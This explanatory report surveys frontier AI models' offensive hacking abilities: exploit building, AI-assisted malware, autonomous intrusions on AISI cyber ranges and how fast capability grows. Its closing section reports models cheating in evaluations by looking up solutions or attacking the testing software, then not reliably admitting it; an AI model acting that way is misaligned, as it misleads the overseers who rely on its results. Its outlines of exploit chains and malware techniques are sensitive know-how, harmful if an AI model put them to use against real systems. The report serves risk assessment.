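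In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 started with an input from a fuzzer that crashed only the debugging version of V8. The ordinary version just displayed a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying fault and built a variant of the input that read past the end of an object. It extended this until it could read any memory in the process, then redirected the program to code of its choice. The same model failed when ASLR and the sandboxes were on.

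Two findings suggest that the headline totals understate what the models can do. In a longer test, Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the two-hour limit, whereas Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped after 30 minutes. The totals also exclude cases where an agent retrieved the hidden value through a different flaw from the one assigned, which happened 69 times with Mythos Preview and 90 times with GPT-5.5. Sometimes the agent found an easier flaw nearby, and in rarer cases it abandoned its assigned flaw as useless and searched for another.

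### GPT-6 Astra

A model may have read about a known flaw, or even seen an exploit for it, during training. OpenAI faced this problem, known as contamination, when it tested GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have remembered some answers, the company then tested it on 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only between June and August. Astra achieved code execution on these much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text.

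During that test Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. These discoveries are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because nobody had published anything about the flaws that the model could have memorized.

OpenAI also had security experts lead tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, neither of which it named. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built a complete exploit chain that ran an attacker's commands on the computer outside the sandbox when an HTML file was opened. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user to root. In June, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and built some exploit primitives in Chromium and Firefox but did not produce a full chain on its own.

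OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", partly because of these results. But "expert-led" can cover anything from choosing a target to suggesting the next step, so the two chains are weaker evidence about what the model would do alone. The ExploitBench results also came from the access level for vetted security users, and ordinary customers get a more restricted model.

The security company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. *FrontierCyber* describes Irregular's main benchmark, which uses current phones, databases, browsers and other real products. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model gets a starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and proves success by recovering a hidden value. This is much closer to an attacker's problem than a test that supplies the flaw, but it also means some challenges may have no solution.

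Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, compared with 34, or 15%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges Irregular labelled Easy, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

Irregular assigns the difficulty labels before any model runs, based on things like how closely people have already examined the software and how many steps an attack is likely to need. The labels apparently don't separate Medium from Hard very well, at least for these models, since Sol did about equally well at all three lower levels and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The overall increase from 34 to 86 doesn't depend on the labels.

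Astra's zero-days in these tests varied a lot in importance. One, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands there. Another allowed code execution in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would also have needed a way to escape the sandbox. A third let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

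Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." This seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser and operating-system exploit chains, but the two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and their tests differed. Irregular fixes the target, goal and resources in advance, while experts leading an open-ended test can follow whatever looks promising. Most plausibly, Astra can sometimes break into a well-defended product but can't do it on demand. That would be enough for a criminal who will take any victim, but less useful to a spy who needs to get into one particular phone.

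Astra also did better on CyScenarioBench, where a model has to carry out an attack with many stages. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On small tasks about avoiding detection, however, the two models scored about the same, at 52% and 51%.

### A thousand ways to become root

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra adapted for security work, to a small group of approved customers. A day earlier, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that uses the company's cyber model to search the Linux kernel for flaws, confirm them, try to exploit them and write patches. In one run it identified 1,724 flaws and used 948 of them, or 55%, to gain administrator-level access, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws*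 (2026). Human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them to the maintainers.

GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same surrounding software (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026), so most of the improvement probably came from the model. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). That is similar to the estimate above for Mythos Preview and V8, but Mythos Preview started with a known flaw and its patch, while OpenAI's figure includes the cost of finding the flaws, though not the human reviewers' time.

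This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can produce exploits in bulk, and it is hard to fake because a test shows whether the program becomes root. But all 948 flaws are local, so an attacker must already be running programs on the machine, perhaps through a stolen password or a flaw in a web server. EternalBlue, the exploit that spread WannaCry, worked across a network. People were also already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

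OpenAI also says that at least ten of the exploitation techniques were previously unknown. If so, the model did more than apply published methods to new flaws. But ten is a small number next to 948, and the new techniques still give an attacker the same root access. The biggest changes are in price and quantity. With a model like this, a group that once hoped to have one or two Linux exploits in reserve could have hundreds.

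The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. GPT-6 Cyber supplied a test that reproduces each flaw. These tests are very useful for repairing the flaws but fall well short of a browser takeover.

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber in the same announcement. Comparisons across announcements are much less reliable. An older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 39.5% in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. GPT-5.6 Cyber is newer and unlikely to be that much worse, so the time limits, the surrounding software or the selection of tasks had probably changed.

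### The payload

Payloads are usually much easier to write than exploits, since plenty of legitimate software also encrypts files or copies them to a server. A model that can write a backup program can do nearly everything needed to write a program that steals documents.

The difficult part is often staying hidden from antivirus software and the people watching a network. In Irregular's tests, the average success rate on small exploitation tasks rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra, while evasion scores hardly changed. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the result suggests that a model can get better at breaking in without getting better at going unnoticed.

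Attackers use AI to write malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-backed group, TEMP.Zagros, that had relied on public tools but began to develop its own with research help from Google's Gemini model. The gain in capability was modest. When the group asked Gemini for help with a script, it also revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the group's operations.

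Some malware sends requests to an AI model while it runs. Google found an experimental example, PROMPTFLUX, in June 2025. Antivirus software often recognises malware by looking for known malicious code, so PROMPTFLUX requests new code from Gemini that will look different. One version requests a complete rewrite every hour. But in at least some samples, its developers had disabled the function that installs the new code, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's computer.

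APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face, for Windows commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents. It runs the model's output without checking it and sends the results to the attackers.

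Neither program does anything very new to its victims. In the 1990s, virus writers were already making programs that altered their own code, and APT28 could simply have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands into the program. Leaving them out probably makes the file look less suspicious to a scanner. But the malware then needs an internet connection and a working account with an AI provider, and it may fail if the model returns a faulty command, so a skilled group may be better off writing the commands itself.

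QUIETVAULT, which Google has also seen in real attacks, steals the tokens that programmers use to log in to code-sharing services, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. The attacker therefore doesn't need an AI account, which the provider could close. The theft itself is familiar, but using the victim's AI tools is closer to a new technique, because few people had such tools on their computers a few years ago.

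Google's findings are more than a year old, and the models in these programs were far weaker than Astra. A new kind of malware would use a model to examine an unfamiliar network, detect that its first approach had failed and switch to another, which WannaCry could not do. PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT use a model for narrower jobs that their developers chose in advance.

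## Can AI attack a whole network without human help?

The best AI models can take over a simulated company network without human help, even one that specialists designed to be secure. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had done this in all 12 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. There is much less evidence about whether a model could take over a real company's network while staff are watching for intruders.

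### Why a long attack is harder than a puzzle

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill, while each step in a network intrusion depends on earlier ones. An attacker might need a password from one machine to log in to a second, and control of the second to reach a third. An AI agent that never finds the password can't reach the third machine, even if it has the skill to break into it.

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps. The agent gets one try at each step and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. Then:

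**chance of finishing the attack = p³²**

An agent that is 95% reliable at each step finishes about 19% of its attacks. It needs to be about 97.9% reliable to finish half of them, and at 99% it finishes about 72%. A model that gets slightly better at individual steps can therefore get much better at completing whole attacks. This improvement can look sudden in a test that counts only finished attacks.

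The formula understates the success rate of an agent that can retry failed steps. If the agent with a 95% success rate per step gets a second, independent try at each one, it fails one step in 400 and finishes 92% of its attacks. An agent that succeeds on 80% of single tries would finish fewer than one attack in a thousand without retries, but 77% with three tries per step. The ability to recover from mistakes can therefore matter more than a low error rate.

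An agent can recover from a failed step only if it notices the failure. If it mistakes an error message for success, it can waste hours building on access it doesn't have. Repeated tries also aren't independent. An agent that doesn't understand a login system will probably fail on the tenth try for the same reason as on the first, so a single hard step can stop every run. Some mistakes are permanent. Too many wrong passwords can lock an account, and a faulty exploit can crash the server that the agent needs. On a defended network, each failed try also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

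### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI began testing models' hacking abilities in 2023 by questioning them in chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute went on to build cyber ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, not very complex, and poor at representing the monitoring defenders use. The puzzles were also becoming too easy. Before April 2025 no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

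The first of two early ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI deliberately left a route for the attacker to find. AISI estimated in April that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours.

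That paper covers seven models released up to February 2026, and none finished. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which the paper equates to about six of the 14 expert hours. An expert would need an average of about 16 minutes for each of those steps and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. Because the steps vary so much in difficulty, counting them overstates how close the model came to finishing.

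In AISI's April comparison, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and larger budgets had kept improving the results. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and did not finish any of its ten runs. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent with that average would finish about one run in five. The failures could be bad luck, but a few hard steps that stopped every run would explain them better.

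Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which finished in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same article reports three successes in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while gentic.news reports two.

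These differences are only weak evidence that one model is better than another, because ten runs is a small sample. If both Mythos checkpoints had the same 45% chance of finishing, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Whether GPT-5.5 succeeded two or three times makes no practical difference. The ranking of these models is uncertain, but by the spring of 2026 two companies clearly had models that could sometimes finish a long attack alone.

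The other early range, Cooling Tower, has a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The most recent models in the AISI paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past three. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint also failed to finish. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

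The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, becoming the first model to finish both ranges. GPT-5.5 had finished only The Last Ones. Because no earlier model had finished Cooling Tower, these three successes are better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved than its extra successes on The Last Ones.

AISI concluded from its April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The ranges had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. A model could therefore retry failed steps with almost no consequences, which, as the arithmetic above suggests, makes a long attack much easier.

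### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

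The most important change in Zero Energy is that AISI did not plant a route into the network, and the designers tried to leave none. The Last Ones was guaranteed to have a way through, although nobody told the model where it was. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes the aim of Zero Energy as testing whether a model can find and exploit an attack path by itself in a network whose designers had considered likely threats and had its security reviewed.

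The company splits its accounts between three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate work, network management, and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and each forest is a separate installation of it. An administrator of one forest doesn't automatically have rights in another. Administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, and computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it harder to forge or read. Endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines, runs automatically.

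Each model started on a computer that had standard hacking tools and could reach the network, but the model had no login details. It received no guidance beyond its goal, which was to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account for the research systems. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on some Windows networks an attacker can log in with the hash alone.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

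| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, since a model with a 78% success rate would do the same about one time in 20. But they are much stronger evidence of reliability than three successes in ten.

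Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, about a third of the model's median time and cost. Some coverage also contrasted those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares breaking into a network with building one. The relevant comparison would be with human attackers on the same network.

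GPT-5.6 Sol did well on shorter tasks, averaging 94% on small network-attack exercises run by Irregular, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. But on Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The two sets of tests differ in many ways, but these results are roughly what one would expect if small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

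The two Astra models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They built new tools and repaired broken ones. This work drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI calls it "original and experimental security research", rather than applying known techniques.

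The range may partly explain why this behavior is new. When a range has a planted route, a model can follow it with familiar techniques and doesn't need to invent new ones, so earlier models may have had fewer chances to behave this way. But Sol was tested on the same network and never reached the goal, so the models must have changed too.

The result also provides evidence that was missing for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating. OpenAI says a model can qualify in two ways, one of which is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Security experts led OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, so it was unclear how much the model could do alone. No person helped the model on Zero Energy, and AISI says its results support the rating.

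The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the network's defences, called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" (quoted in KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

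### How Zero Energy differs from a real company

AISI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do, because it switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

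The lack of a security team probably matters more. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them. In a real company, staff might disconnect a suspicious machine or change a stolen password, and the attacker would lose hours of work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give an attentive team plenty of time to react. A distracted or understaffed team might still miss the attack, especially overnight.

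The test also did not measure whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or do damage afterwards. GPT-6 Astra's middling scores on Irregular's evasion tasks give some reason to doubt that the models could stay hidden. On a monitored network, an agent that experiments for hours may have to choose between trying more ideas and avoiding detection.

A misconfigured router in the range also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into its outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as a position of assumed compromise, as if the attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could gain initial access.

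It is unclear how much starting inside the network helped the models. Many real attackers first get in through a stolen password or a deceptive email, so starting inside is not unrealistic. Unlike those attackers, the models had no login details. AISI plans to test starting outside and starting inside the network separately in the next version.

Some of the network's defences were weaker than they could have been. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an isolated part of memory, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The computers also ran software from before September 2026, so they were missing at least ten weeks of updates. An up-to-date network with every protection on might have closed some of the routes that the models used. (Delays of that order are hardly unusual, though, as WannaCry showed.)

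Other differences between Zero Energy and real networks could help or hurt an attacker. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services to manage their accounts. It also has no real users and no forgotten old equipment. A real network takes an agent more time and tokens to explore, but it has more mistakes to exploit and employees to deceive. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download new tools.

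In reply to these caveats, AISI says people should treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better surrounding software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve on it. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who could step in whenever the agent got stuck.

The result is a minimum for what the Astra models can do on an undefended network of this kind, because a test can miss things a model is able to do, but 23 successful runs show that the models can do the task. It is less convincing as a minimum for the danger to real companies. More computing power would make an attack on Zero Energy more likely to succeed, but an alert security team would make it less likely, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The models could succeed much less often on a defended network.

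It also covers only one company's models. AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, but for now there is no direct comparison with the latest models from Anthropic or Google.

### A five-step attack on a real system

Cyber ranges have a weakness as tests because they are built to be attacked. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise on the institute's own research platform, which was built for another purpose and runs on Amazon's cloud service. AISI's engineers spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for misconfigurations (insecure settings).

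They worked on a staging copy, a separate version that organisations use to try out changes. It contained no real data but had the same defences as the live platform, and the findings applied to both. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to see other researchers' data, gain more rights or steal login details.

In the simplest of the three methods AISI tried, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported problems. This produced the most findings rated "high" or "critical", but many turned out to be less serious or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and some were problems that the code already guarded against elsewhere. Experienced engineers had to sort through all the findings, so this method took the most human time overall, even though it needed the least work to set up. Open-source maintainers have the same problem with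 AI-generated bug reports.

The other two methods let a model act on the running system. In one, an agent worked by itself, while in the other a security researcher approved each action and followed up the most promising leads by hand. Both methods uncovered a flaw in how the platform kept users apart. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything.

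One model found this attack using less than £150 in tokens, and tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000. Neither figure includes two weeks of staff time. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the flaw.

This attack was much shorter than the ones in the ranges, with five steps rather than 32, and the attacker started with a legitimate account. But nobody had planted the flaw or designed the platform as a test. The platform belonged to an organisation that studies AI hacking, so many less careful organisations probably have similar flaws.

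The exercise also provides some of the evidence about detection that Zero Energy lacks. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected network traffic. So the retries that help an agent through a long attack can also expose it, if the organisation has good monitoring and someone acts on the alerts in time. AISI's exercise did not measure how quickly a security team would have responded.

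## How fast is the capability growing?

Two research groups have estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best AI models can complete has doubled roughly every five or six months since 2024. Two models released in April 2026 then did much better than one group's trend predicted. There is no good estimate of the rate since then, partly because the newest models solve nearly all of the longest tasks in the tests. The published rates also depend heavily on how many tokens the testers let the models use.

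### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Benchmark scores are an awkward way to measure growth, because a model that goes from 40% to 80% hasn't necessarily become twice as good, and no model can score above 100%. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take human experts. METR developed the method mostly on software tasks, and other researchers have since applied it to hacking.

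The researchers collect tasks that take anywhere from seconds to many hours, and they time human experts doing them or ask experts for estimates. They then run the model on every task and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)**

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and H is the model's 50% horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. The number b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of the length cuts the odds of success by the same factor.

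Suppose H is three hours and b is 1, so each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1, or 50%, on a three-hour task, 2 to 1, or 67%, on a 90-minute task, and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 45-minute task. The model's 80% horizon is 45 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. It would also complete 20% of 12-hour tasks.

In general, the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b), so the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider when success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer. If b were 0.5, a model with the same three-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 11 minutes. The 50% figure may be more relevant to a criminal who attacks hundreds of companies and doesn't mind failing at half of them.

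As Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, a three-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. Kwa puts the usual error in METR's horizons at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for recent models. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. A long horizon on hacking puzzles is therefore weak evidence about other parts of an attack, such as deceiving an employee.

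### The two main estimates

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) made an early estimate of hacking horizons from five benchmarks. The best models of the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take humans six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed that study's weaknesses. Each model had tried each task only once, many of the human times relied on AI assistance, and all of the longer tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles.

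Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit according to Manifund's *What this grant produced*, published a larger study in 2026. Ten professional hackers calibrated the time estimates for its 291 tasks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*. The benchmarks ranged from short command-line exercises to reproducing flaws in real software. The oldest model tested, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. The newest, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

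Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 5.7 months. The two newest models were above both trend lines, which suggests that even the faster rate slightly understates current growth.

Joining the two studies together would give a rise from six minutes to three hours in about eight months, which means a doubling in less than two months. Most of that jump probably comes from the new tasks, human times and test conditions, so a trend within one study is much more trustworthy than a comparison between studies.

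AISI reports that in 2023 models could complete only apprentice-level hacking tasks, which need less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years' experience. To measure the rate of progress, AISI uses its "narrow suite", a set of self-contained exercises that test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and focused on the 80% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

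In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. AISI had few models to fit the trend to, but the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out.

Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth, and two models released in the same month are too few to show which.

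Later evidence makes an isolated jump less likely. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's multi-stage benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of 11 in June, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten. Astra also took over AISI's Zero Energy network, which Sol had failed to do.

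Progress has been uneven, though. Irregular judged Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, while Astra was far ahead of Sol. None of these results can be converted into a doubling time, and AISI's blog listed no newer estimate as of 25 November.

### Why a few months matter

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. A horizon that starts at T hours and doubles every d months reaches T × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. The table applies this formula to a model with a three-hour horizon.

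| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8.5 hours | 24 hours |
| 5.7 months | 13 hours | 56 hours |
| 4.7 months | 18 hours | 103 hours |

After one year, the fastest rate gives a horizon about twice as long as the slowest. After two years, the slowest rate gives three working days and the fastest gives more than two and a half working weeks. AISI's estimate moved from the top row to the bottom row between November 2025 and February 2026, so a two-year forecast made in November would have been out of date by February.

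The projection assumes that growth stays exponential, which AISI describes as an imperfect model and not a prediction. It also assumes that Lyptus's 50% horizon and AISI's 80% horizon grow in the same way, which is reasonable only if b stays about the same from one model to the next.

### Token budgets

AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones. The limit makes measured horizons too short and seems to make growth look too slow.

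In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, they would be doubling about every 2.9 months at the larger one.

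The effect comes partly from the length of the tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs for the same task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

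Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They concluded that fixed token budgets understate what models can do by more as the models improve. The models learned whether each answer was correct, which is fairly realistic because a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

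Lyptus found a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had ten million tokens instead of two million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The increase probably overstates the effect of the extra tokens. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* notes that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so the model got a second try at those and kept its earlier successes. The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest task AgentLab lists takes an expert 6.8 hours.

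A low-budget score is still useful. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that small budgets indicate what attackers with little money could do, and large budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could do. But neither score is a complete measure of the model's ability. METR (2026) similarly concludes that a metric has to account for spending when extra spending keeps raising the score.

### Running out of hard tasks

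Cybench, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles, was once a demanding test. Peters reports that by November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of Anthropic's selection from it on the first attempt. On CVE-Bench, a web application test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 40% in August 2025, and the company's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80% three months later.

Peters planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym to the time-horizon study because they use real software. In CyberGym, a model has to trigger known memory errors in real programs. AgentLab gives expert times of about three to six and a half hours for the CyberGym tasks that Lyptus used. A model with a ten-hour horizon should already solve most of those tasks, so CyberGym can't distinguish between the strongest models for long either.

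When models score close to 100% on a benchmark, the scores understate progress, because two models that differ greatly can get nearly the same score. Time horizons have a related problem, because AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 12. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A 14-hour horizon is longer than any of these tasks, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve and could be too high or too low. METR's trend has a similar ceiling, since its fitting rule excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026).

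Models can solve nearly every task of eight hours or more, yet the frontier's 80% horizon at the same budget is only about two hours. The most likely explanation is that they fail some shorter tasks, and the six long ones are too few to outweigh those failures. GPT-5.5 averaged only 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. It also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

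### Remembered answers and cheating

Answers memorized in training inflate a model's score on public benchmarks. They probably inflate the measured growth rate too, since newer models are more likely to have been trained on text about old puzzles.

According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a set of recent flaws. OpenAI used the recent flaws to check for contamination, meaning that the model had seen the benchmark's answers in training. Remembered answers may account for much of the gap, but the recent flaws may also be harder.

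Private tasks reduce this risk. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes exercises that the company keeps secret and designs to avoid overlap with public ones. Outsiders can't check the quality of secret tasks, but these tasks probably measure growth better than famous puzzles with published solutions.

A model can also get a false success by cheating, for instance by looking up the solution or attacking the testing software instead of the target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for this behaviour tried it in some runs without being asked to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another AI model to detect the attempts and treats the rates as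 minimums because that model may have missed some.

In one case, a setup error by AISI made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and set off a security alert at the institute, though it did no damage.

Undetected cheating makes a model look better than it is. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected the results, but it says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts to cheat are no more common among more capable models, so cheating is more likely to distort a single model's score than the long-term trend. This could change if stronger models get better at hiding their cheating. Asking models whether they cheated is little help, because they didn't reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

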